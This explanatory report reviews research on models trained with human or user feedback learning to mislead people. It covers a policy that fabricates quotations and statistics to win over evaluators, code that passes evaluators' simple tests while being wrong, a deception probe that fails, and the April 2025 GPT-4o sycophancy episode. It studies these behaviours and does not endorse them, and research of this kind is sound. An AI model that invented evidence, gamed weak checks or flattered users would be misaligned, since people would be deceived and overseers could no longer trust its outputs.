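| Error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% |

The starting policy is the same in both columns, but its figures differ, probably because the choice of questions depended on which ones the trained policy got right.

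According to the paper's abstract, the false positive rate on QuALITY rose "by 24.1%". This figure is the task-specific result in percentage points: the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so evaluators accepted wrong answers 59% more often than before. With the general reward model, the rate rose by 23.5 points, or 50% in relative terms. Each comparison used about 100 questions, so chance would typically move the difference by about seven points. Either rise is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which questions the researchers drew.

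Evaluators misjudged answers from the policy trained with the task-specific reward model 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. After RLHF, they also more often gave wrong answers a 100% chance of being correct, though Wen and colleagues call their confidence analysis preliminary and warn against reading these percentages as true probabilities.

In these figures, an evaluator who answered 50% counted as rejecting the answer. That was scored as correct if the answer was wrong and as an error if it was right. Some of the rise in false positives may therefore come from people who would have been unsure about the starting policy's argument but found the trained policy's convincing. The trained policy still misled them, but they hadn't necessarily seen through the earlier argument.

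The paper's text doesn't say how evaluators treated right answers, but one can work out roughly what happened. An accepted wrong answer counts once toward approval and once toward the error rate, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

approval − error rate = share of answers right and accepted − share of answers right and rejected

With the task-specific reward model, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6, so approval minus the error rate fell by 9.6 points. If half of the answers were right both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of right answers fell by about 10 points. With the general reward model, the difference rose by 2.0 points, and acceptance of right answers barely changed.

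The samples are small, so these estimates could be off by several points. They still count against the idea that RLHF only made the policy a better writer, since better writing should also have made its right answers more convincing. Those answers may have become less convincing because evaluators sometimes caught an invented quotation and rejected the correct answer it was meant to support. The researchers don't report whether this happened.

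### Invented evidence and consistent arguments

Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the evaluators' written reasons to find out what had changed. Both the starting policy and the trained one made up evidence, but the trained policy's was more believable. The starting policy's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed.

In one example, the question was what would happen if funds were redirected in relation to open access journals. The options were that it could improve the publications or that it would increase publishers' funds. Both policies chose the second. The starting policy argued in general terms that publishers would save money and attract more submissions. The trained policy presented what looked like long quotations from the article, with named researchers, dates and sums, including annual gains of $1.7 billion for the UK economy and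 $16 billion for the US economy. The researchers identify these statistics as fabricated. An evaluator accepted the answer and wrote that the "statement and statistics in the article" showed it was correct.

The quoted figures were also irrelevant. They concern the benefit to whole economies, so even if they had been genuine, they wouldn't have shown that publishers would receive more money. The evaluator seems to have been impressed by how the evidence looked, without finding it in the article or asking what it proved.

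The trained policy also used real text selectively. One question asked whether the Belphins, beings in a science fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both policies wrongly answered that they were aliens and quoted the story in support. An evaluator objected that the starting policy's quotation didn't rule out that the Belphins were robots. The trained policy picked other passages, and the evaluator judged that it "provides the evidence needed".

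The starting policy often revealed its errors by arguing inconsistently. In one case it defended one option and then the other, and the evaluator pointed out the inconsistency. The trained policy tended to stick to its choice. When its reasoning was faulty, the error was usually subtler, such as a doubtful causal inference in an otherwise coherent argument.

Length may also have helped. In the published example about journals, the trained policy's argument is longer than the starting policy's. A longer argument can include more apparent evidence, and reading it leaves an evaluator less of the three minutes to check the passage. Wen and colleagues don't separate the effect of length from that of the arguments' content.

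The researchers warn that developers may not notice such behavior by reading a few samples. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers could easily see that their summarizers were copying, but a developer who reads a well-argued wrong answer has to judge whether it is correct, just as the evaluator did, and can make the same mistake.

### Checks on the evaluators and on the training

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two policies to check whether a few gullible people had produced the result. More than 70% of evaluators did worse on the trained policy with either reward model, as the table shows. In both cases, a statistical test put the probability of such a large average increase in error rate at 0.003 if RLHF had made no difference. The researchers also dropped people who agreed with the model too readily, which should have made the remaining group harder to fool.

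Evaluators might have put less effort into judging the trained policy's answers. Nearly all of them used the full three minutes for both policies, so time could hardly have shown a difference in effort. They also didn't know which policy had written an answer. This is better protection against uneven effort, but a confident argument could still have made them check less, in which case the argument would have caused the lower effort.

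The researchers didn't vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability, a comparison they say deserves study. Their result therefore applies to experienced readers in a hurry. Someone with an hour could have looked up every quotation, and the false positive rate might then have been much lower for both policies.

As another check, Wen and colleagues trained the policy again, rewarding it only when it picked the right option. Evaluators then judged its answers on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives rose much less than with the reward models. This suggests that the persuasive wrong answers came from the reward models rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

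However, the comparison changes two things at once. Rewarding correctness rewarded the policy for choosing the right option, but it also meant that the quality of the argument no longer affected the score. Wen and colleagues report that the explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure". Since "unsure" counted as rejection, poor arguments alone would have kept the false positive rate down.

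### What the policy and the reward models could not see

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study and began by rerunning its code for the general reward model. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But in their runs the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which they hadn't known.

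A policy that nearly always gives the same letter is right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly divided. Chandna and colleagues report similar accuracy for the original policies, about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. This suggests that the policy chose an answer regardless of the story and argued for it, and that RLHF made it better at arguing.

The critics traced the problem to the code that prepared the stories, which cut each one to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code could have kept over eight times as much. To estimate the effect, the critics gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the shortened stories insufficient.

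If the opening settled 12–14% of the questions and the policy guessed on the rest, it could have been right at most 56–57% of the time. That limit is probably a little too low, because the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text settled the answer *unambiguously*, and a partial clue can improve a guess without meeting that standard. The original run that rewarded correctness improved accuracy, which suggests the policy had something to learn from, if that run used the same shortened stories.

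The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but no part of the story. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions this. A table of training data in the appendix hints at it by omitting the story from the task-specific reward model's inputs. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader couldn't have relied on the omission.

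The information available differed a good deal at each stage:

| Who or what judged | What it judged | Access to the story | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who set the correct answers | The four options | Full | No limit |
| Labelers for the task-specific reward model | Arguments by people or GPT-4 | Not the whole story, but a tool to check quotations | No limit |
| Chatbot Arena users | Replies to their own prompts | Not applicable | Often about a minute |
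| Both reward models, during RLHF | The policy's arguments | None | – |
| The 35 evaluators | Arguments from before and after RLHF | Full | Three minutes |

### Accurate labels could have had the same effect

The missing story matters for deciding whether labelers were to blame. Suppose that a reward model tries to predict whether a labeler accepted an answer. Its best prediction is

P(labeler accepts | question, options, answer, argument)

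The reward model was not given the story, so it had to give nearly the same score to two arguments that read equally well, even if one quoted the story accurately and the other invented its quotations. The labelers could have told them apart, because a tool in the earlier study marked which quotations were genuine. The reward model was not given those marks either, so it could learn only which kinds of argument labelers tended to accept.

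Even with perfect labels, if correct answers in the earlier study usually came with confident arguments and detailed quotations, a reward model would learn to favor those features rather than correctness. The policy could then produce both without reading the story. Wen and colleagues suggest that reward models inherit people's weaknesses, but they didn't measure how often the labelers accepted wrong answers or whether the labelers favored rhetoric.

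The general reward model's errors are even harder to trace to labelers' mistakes. Chatbot Arena users judge replies to their own questions and often know what they wanted. During RLHF, the reward model scored arguments about a story that wasn't in its input, a task that probably resembled few of the comparisons in its training data. Some of its errors may be failures to predict what a person with access to the story would have chosen.

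Neither reward model could check whether a quotation was real, so the policy was not penalized for inventing one. By contrast, the labelers who rewarded copied summaries in 2019 could find the copied sentences in the source.

### Wen and colleagues' reply

Chandna and colleagues discussed their findings with the original researchers, who didn't accept the criticism. The version of the critique on the online forum LessWrong includes the original researchers' reply.

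Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the package they used. They agree that leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but say many other companies may not.

The researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to simulate realistic supervision, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer a model gives. They add that earlier research on supervising models also gave judges less information than the models had.

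The researchers also deny that they caused the deception on purpose. They never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that training with an exploitable reward doesn't make the result intentional, because by that standard any exploitation of an imperfect automatic score would be intentional. The evaluators differed enough from the reward models that fooling the evaluators was a further, unintended step. The researchers acknowledge that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

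The point about deception is fair. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers even though they had the full passage, which the reward models lacked. The problems critics found with the training don't change that measurement, and the policy's arguments still convinced people who could have checked them.

The defense for leaving the story out of the task-specific reward model's input is weaker. The labelers whose judgments trained it had no time limit and had a tool for checking quotations. Without the story, the reward model represented a judge with less information than either those labelers or the evaluators had. Even a hurried person with the story open can search it for a suspicious quotation.

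Removing the text a question is about can be harmful even if truncation is common. A developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would presumably remove those questions or shorten the stories in another way. The reply also describes the flaws in the reward models as part of the design of a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build to study a problem. But the paper had presented its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and said that the behavior emerged from "standard, innocuous practices". A reader would have expected the policy's input to usually contain the answer and the reward model to be able to recognize it.

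### The corrected runs

Chandna and colleagues tested whether the result would hold in a more realistic setup by retraining with the general reward model and giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. The stories were too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1, which has eight billion parameters and can process 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy had answered first and argued afterward.

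With all of these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward rose with it. The policy also stopped favoring one letter. Training against a reward model derived from Chatbot Arena preferences can therefore teach a policy to answer correctly, at least when both models have the text.

To isolate the effect of the story, the critics then shortened it again for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, while keeping Llama 3.1, the reasoning step and the new prompts. The policy learned little and its accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story was responsible for most of the gain in accuracy.

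But the critics found no reward hacking in this run either. *Reward hacking* generally means raising a score without doing the task it is supposed to measure, and they defined it here as the training reward going up while correctness goes down. If the missing text alone had caused the original problem, removing that text again should have brought the problem back. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless say in their summary that the missing text was "entirely" responsible. Their run suggests that the change of model, the reasoning step or the prompts also mattered. They didn't test these separately because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors and their academic budget was limited. They argue that a result that disappears after any of these changes is fragile.

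The new prompts describe a system that checks each quotation against the story and shows the reward model whether it is genuine. They also instruct the reward model to distrust quotations that fail the check and to give its lowest scores to wrong answers with incorrect arguments. This removes much of the benefit of inventing quotations, even when the reward model can't see the story. If the check was still running when the critics withheld the story from the reward model, it could explain why the original behavior didn't return.

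The critics' definition of reward hacking is also narrower than U-Sophistry. In the original study, accuracy fell by only about two points, while evaluators' approval rose by more than nine. Wen and colleagues found that people were persuaded without good reason, which can happen whether accuracy falls slightly or stays level. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises could still be learning to mislead people. To find out, the critics would have had to show its arguments to evaluators, but they ran no human study.

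They also reran only one of the paper's three setups. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem because it also never saw the stories, but they didn't retrain with it. For the programming task, they found less severe truncation and didn't retrain a corrected policy. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from labels by hired annotators.

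No one appears to have repeated the human study with the corrected setup, so it isn't known how persuasive the more accurate policy's remaining errors are. That policy is 72% accurate, so 28% of its answers are wrong. If evaluators accepted 70.2% of those wrong answers, as they did after RLHF in the original study, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and accepted, compared with about 35% for the original policy after training and 22% before. People would receive slightly fewer convincing errors than before RLHF, even though each wrong answer would be much more likely to convince them.

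## Code: wrong programs that passed evaluators' checks

Programs are easier to grade than arguments about a story, because a computer can run them. Wen and colleagues used this in the programming half of their study, in which a policy wrote solutions to problems and students judged whether they worked. As with the reading questions, evaluators accepted more of the policy's wrong outputs after training. But here the policy's reward came from a short program that the researchers wrote to imitate how people check code, not from any human labels.

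### A reward that imitated evaluators

The problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Each has a description, a reference solution and, on average, 34 *unit tests*. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares its output with the right answer. The people who designed these tests had no time limit, and Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them.

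The researchers could not find enough human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how their evaluators worked. The evaluators often wrote unit tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and kept them simple. They did not try complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers turned this habit into a rule:

R_train = 1 if the program passes the two simplest unit tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise

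The two simplest tests were defined as the two that the most programs from the starting policy passed.

The two simplest tests belong to the full set, so a correct program always gets the reward. A program that passes those two and fails all the others gets the same reward. Human labelers also accept wrong programs, but unlike this rule, they sometimes reject correct ones.

The researchers later checked the two-test rule against the students' judgments and found that it predicted a person's judgment almost as well as a second person's judgment did, and better than full correctness did. The rule's correlation with the students' judgments was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's, and 0.49 between people's judgments and full correctness.

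The experiment can show what happens when a policy trains on shallow checks and people then check its work in a similar way, but not what the policy would have learned from people's labels. With a correlation of 0.59, the rule accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's judgments, and it may err on different programs than people do. It applies the same two tests to every program for a given problem, while labelers would each choose their own. It also ignores how the code is written, whereas a labeler might reject a program that is impossible to follow. Wen and colleagues call the training RLHF, but people influenced the reward only through the pilot study and the tests they had written for APPS.

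### Ten students, ten minutes per program

The researchers started with Deepseek-Coder-7B, a programming model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 2,148 reference solutions, then ran reinforcement learning with the two-test reward on 2,165 problems.

The researchers hired 20 evaluators, mostly university students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, the language the policy used. Each judged 10 programs for practice. The researchers kept 10 evaluators and dropped those who cheated, such as by submitting explanations that read like ChatGPT's, or were too careless, such as by typing a test in the wrong format and then blaming the program.

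Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on any input. The researchers disabled copying so evaluators couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. As with the reading questions, evaluators rated their confidence without knowing which policy had written the program.

The researchers designed the payments to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure". Evaluators earned $9 for a correct decision at 100% confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence, they earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. An evaluator who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming 100% confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Even so, evaluators claimed only 75% confidence for most of the additional wrong programs they accepted after the model's training. The researchers suggest that the student evaluators knew the problems were hard and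 hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### What changed after training

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the model was trained on human feedback, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share that was correct barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false positive rate rose by 18.3 points, which made them 62% more likely to accept a wrong program.

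Approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4 points. Accepting a wrong program raises both equally, so almost all of the rise in approval seems to have come from wrong programs.

A drop in effort doesn't explain the mistakes. The student evaluators spent 18 seconds longer on the trained policy's programs, wrote slightly more tests and varied them more. They were close to the ten-minute limit with both policies, so they might have caught more errors with more time.

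The statistical evidence is weaker than for the reading questions because there were only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors on the trained policy's programs. The average increase had a p-value of 0.049, just below the customary threshold of 0.05, so a change at least this large would turn up in about one study in twenty even if training made no difference. If each evaluator were equally likely to get better or worse, at least nine of the ten would change in the same direction about 2% of the time. Training therefore fairly likely made the programs harder to judge, but the size of the effect could be quite different with another ten students.

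### How wrong programs got through

Wen and colleagues compared wrong programs from the starting policy and the trained policy, and read the evaluators' explanations. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained policy's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests.

The paper's main example concerns a list in which every number is 1 or −1. For each of several segments of the list, the program must print 1 if some reordering of the whole list makes the segment add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. Such a reordering exists exactly when the segment's length is even and the list has enough 1s and enough −1s for each to fill half the segment.

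The starting policy put its rule in a short helper function, a named block of code that does one job. After sorting the list, this function checked only the two numbers at the ends of the segment and printed 1 if they canceled out. It would accept the full list −1, −1, 1, which adds up to −1 rather than zero. Evaluators easily found the mistake because the rule was isolated in a few lines.

The trained policy's program had no helper functions. It kept a running total inside nested loops and conditions, and evaluators who struggled to follow the code wrote tests instead. The program passed all of their tests, and they accepted it. It passes 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests, while the program they had easily rejected passes 58.3%.

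Given the list 1, −1 and the segment that covers both numbers, this program wrongly prints 0, even though the two numbers already add up to zero. A test with two numbers would have exposed the error, so the program passed as much because of the evaluators' choice of tests as because of its tangled code.

The students also tended to look first for certain familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In one problem, people queue for 25-ruble tickets with notes of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The starting policy's program looked at the notes one and two places back in the queue without checking that those places existed, and evaluators quickly rejected it. (Wen and colleagues write that this would cause an out-of-bounds error. In Python, a position before the start of a list wraps around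 to its end, so the program would look at the wrong person's note instead, which is also a bug.)

The trained policy's program checked that there was a customer two places back before looking at that customer, but it then miscounted the change. Suppose five customers pay with notes of 25, 25, 25, 100 and 50 rubles. The clerk needs all three 25s to give change for the 100 and has nothing left for the last customer. The program subtracts only one 25 and outputs that everyone can get change. It passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote for it.

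The researchers measured the structure of the incorrect programs to see whether such examples were typical. Those from the trained policy had fewer helper functions and higher *cyclomatic complexity* (the number of independent paths through a program, which grows with each loop and condition).

Training reduced the obvious mistakes because a program that crashes on a simple test gets no reward. The tangled code is harder to explain. The reward came from running the programs, so confusing a reader couldn't have increased it. The policy may have added special cases until the simple tests passed, or its code may have become less clear because nothing in the reward favored clarity. The results from the two-test reward don't show whether labelers who read the code would have discouraged this style or encouraged it by accepting programs they couldn't follow.

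### Training on the full set of tests

In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only when its program passed all the unit tests for a problem. This is a cleaner comparison than the matching run on the reading questions, because only the number of tests the policy must pass changes.

Correctness improved, while students' approval changed little on a random 160 of the 250 problems in the main study. On those problems, the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. The paper's text includes no exact rates, only the statement that such policies mislead people "far less often when incorrect". Students' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was right. These results suggest that the convincing errors arose because the two tests were weak.

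Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the trained policy's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had earlier scored 99.3% (guessing scores 50%) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the trained policy, even the best version of the probe did little better than guessing.

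### Problems and programs cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues object that the programming experiment also cut off text. The published settings allowed 768 tokens for a problem and its solution together and reserved 384 for the solution, so the software kept only the first 384 tokens of each problem description. The critics give the share of affected problems as about 35% in their summary and roughly 30% where they describe the check.

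The policy could also write at most 384 tokens of code, and the reward depended only on those tokens. The critics suggest that this may have led it to write denser programs, since a program that ran past the limit would probably fail its tests. If the end of a description was cut off, the policy might also have written more complicated code to cover cases that the missing part could have mentioned. Either change would make the programs harder for students to read, even if training didn't reward persuasion.

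However, many of the problems were still solvable. Chandna and colleagues ran the published starting policy on their reconstruction of the APPS test data, and it solved 35% of the problems, close to the rate in the original study. In the LessWrong version of the critique, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cuts explained most of the effect on programming, but that they would want more analysis to rule it out.

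The run on the full set of tests is evidence that the cuts aren't the complete explanation. That run probably used the same limits, so its policy would have worked from the same shortened descriptions and been pushed just as strongly toward compact code, yet its errors misled students much less. But the researchers don't report whether its programs were easier to read, so the limits may still have contributed to the tangled style.

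### Weak tests in later studies

Many developers now train programming models on unit tests instead of human judgments, and later work has examined the effects of weak tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of each small model on the same 250 basic Python exercises. One version was rewarded for passing the exercises' original tests, about three each, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang chose the main comparisons in advance and repeated the training with five random starting points.

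On new exercises, the models trained on few tests scored only 0.2 percentage points below the others. According to Zhang's analysis, a gap of more than about 0.75 points is unlikely. In the main group of runs, 2,821 programs earned reward on the original tests but failed the larger set. Inspection showed that about 48% of these programs were wrong, while in the rest the apparent error came from the tests.

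Zhang found little sign that the models had learned to exploit the weak tests. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs leveled off within the first few steps of training, and the models had written the same kinds of wrong programs before this training. Zhang interprets this to mean that the weak tests selected errors the models already made.

Selection of this kind could explain much of what Wen and colleagues observed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35 of every 100 programs from a starting policy are correct, 20 are wrong but pass two simple tests, and 45 are wrong and fail them. If training triples the odds of the programs that pass relative to those that fail, the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 31% to 57%. This happens because the policy writes fewer of the programs that people would have caught, even though it hasn't learned any new way to mislead them.

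But selection should also have raised the share of correct programs, since they always pass the simple tests. In the invented example, their share rises from 35% to 50%, whereas Wen and colleagues found almost no improvement. This difference would make sense if the policy solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, because the hard ones would have had almost no correct programs to select. Otherwise, training must have favored wrong programs in some other way too. One could find out by sampling many programs per problem from the starting policy and checking whether they already included the trained policy's errors, much as Zhang did.

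The two studies aren't directly equivalent. Wen and colleagues chose the two easiest of about 34 tests, while Zhang used each exercise's original tests unchanged. Zhang's models were also smaller, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps. Above all, Zhang measured which programs passed tests, not which ones people would accept.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes two experiments in which faulty tests were used to train a model on math and programming problems. In one, the training data included exercises whose tests let wrong programs pass. In the other, it included exercises whose tests could reject correct programs. The paper reports that both kinds of error can harm training, causing the model to settle early on inferior solutions or training to collapse. Because the faulty exercises were added deliberately, the experiments show that bad tests can do harm, but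 not how much harm they usually do.

Replacing the students with AI evaluators might not help. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that AI agents assigned to grade code often read it without running anything. The tests they do write are often too few or too simple to reveal real bugs, much like the students' 2.4 tests per program.

AI evaluators, like labelers, can make the same mistakes as one another. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three AI judges each accepted between 26% and 60% of a set of wrong programs. All three accepted the same 16.4% of the programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes were independent, so requiring all three to approve would still have let those programs through. Wen and colleagues don't report how often their students accepted the same wrong program, so it is unclear how often a second student would have caught a program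 that had fooled the first.

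## Products trained on their users' reactions, 2025 and 2026

A company with a popular chatbot or code editor can collect judgments without hiring labelers, because its users click a thumbs-up, leave a heart or accept a suggested line of code. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each described turning such reactions into a reward. OpenAI's chatbot began to flatter people, Meta's began to say goodbye for no reason, and Cursor's coding model began to avoid writing code. Users' preferences probably explain part of the flattery but less of the goodbyes. Cursor's problems came from the way its engineers converted reactions into reward.

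### How users differ from hired labelers

A developer can give hired labelers instructions, train them, compare their choices and dismiss the careless ones, as OpenAI did for its 2020 summarization models. Users who click a thumbs-up have no instructions, so a click may mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or that the user was in a good mood. Usually nobody else judges the same reply, so the developer can't measure how often users agree.

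Users also decide when to react, whereas hired labelers judge whatever the developer sends them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people left a heart on only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. A reward based on those hearts reflects the people who like to leave them and the conversations in which they do.

Unlike most hired labelers, users have a stake in the answer, which can make them better or worse judges. Someone who needs a working program will notice if it crashes, and knows better than a contractor what the request meant. Han and colleagues similarly favor using reactions because hired annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about. But someone who asks whether they were right in a quarrel may want to be told they were. Crowdworkers tended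 to prefer replies that matched the user's views, and users have more reason to, since the views are their own.

A chatbot may also have information about the person who will judge its reply, from the current conversation or stored notes on earlier ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally has no such information about a hired annotator. Training on annotators' ratings can therefore teach it only habits that please annotators on average, while training on users' reactions can teach it different habits for different users. They name Anthropic's 2022 project, whose crowdworkers judged replies in their own chats, as the main exception.

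What counts as a mistake is less obvious when the labelers are the customers, because a company could decide that whatever users like is right by definition. OpenAI and Meta both also trained on other measures of a good answer, so they did not go that far. Users can also disagree with their own earlier reactions, for example when they enjoy a compliment and later realize that the chatbot compliments everyone.

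### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gives a milder example. A user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

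By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

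OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

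Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid reply initially scores 1 point higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.4. After any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.6 and training still favors it, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.2. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, so it could miss such an effect until it examined the combined model.

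### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI first tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behavior with that of other users. The results suggested that people liked the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

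OpenAI writes that some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. In either case, OpenAI knew of the testers' unease and released the update because users had responded well.

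The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same user reactions. OpenAI used such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a policy that learns to flatter will do well in both training and the test. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of the same problem with hired labelers.

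It is less clear why an update that did well in the test drew so many complaints within days. The people who complained publicly may have had different tastes from the average tester. Or users may enjoy one flattering reply but tire of constant praise. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fits the second possibility. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But it published no data showing whether people who had liked the update later came to dislike it.

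### How much user ratings explain

OpenAI attributes only part of the change to ratings. It writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this likely amplified the shift. It has also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their article includes no measurement to support this.

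Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that these included the March version that OpenAI restored. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have caused flattery in March. However, OpenAI's first post describes teaching models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of its usual method, so the company may already have used this data in some other way.

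OpenAI could have tested this explanation by retraining the April update without the thumbs signal and comparing how often the two versions flattered people. It could also have counted how often users gave a thumbs-up to flattering replies and to candid ones. It has published neither result. User ratings plausibly contributed to the flattery, and OpenAI is better placed than anyone to know, but outsiders can't tell how much they contributed.

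After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also said it was revising how it used feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not announce an end to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in either post.

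Developers can also use reactions as a warning instead of a reward. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user became more upset or discouraged as the chat went on. The judges then examine what ChatGPT did in those conversations. A developer who uses reactions only in this way can investigate why a user was unhappy before deciding whether the model should have answered differently.

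Users' reactions can affect a product even if they aren't part of the reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company that chooses among versions by how often people return can select for flattery without training on thumbs-up ratings.

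### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta's researchers published a much more detailed account of training on reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which the researchers call a Love Reaction. They chose hearts because the meaning seemed clear and because people who left them were more likely to keep using the product. When the share of messages with hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

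The reward model, called P[Love], estimates the probability p that a reply will receive a heart. It learned from a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label showing whether the user left a heart. The researchers raised the share of examples with hearts from about 0.1% to 10% so that the model would see enough of them. The loss for one example is

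loss = −log p if the user left a heart, and −log(1 − p) if not

Silence therefore counts against a reply, although a user who leaves no heart may have been perfectly satisfied.

A heart is also harder to interpret than a choice between two replies to the same message, because the user may be reacting to the whole conversation or to its subject. A reward model can lower its loss by recognizing the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts, without learning which replies they prefer. P[Love] scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time, but it may have done this partly by recognizing the kind of conversation.

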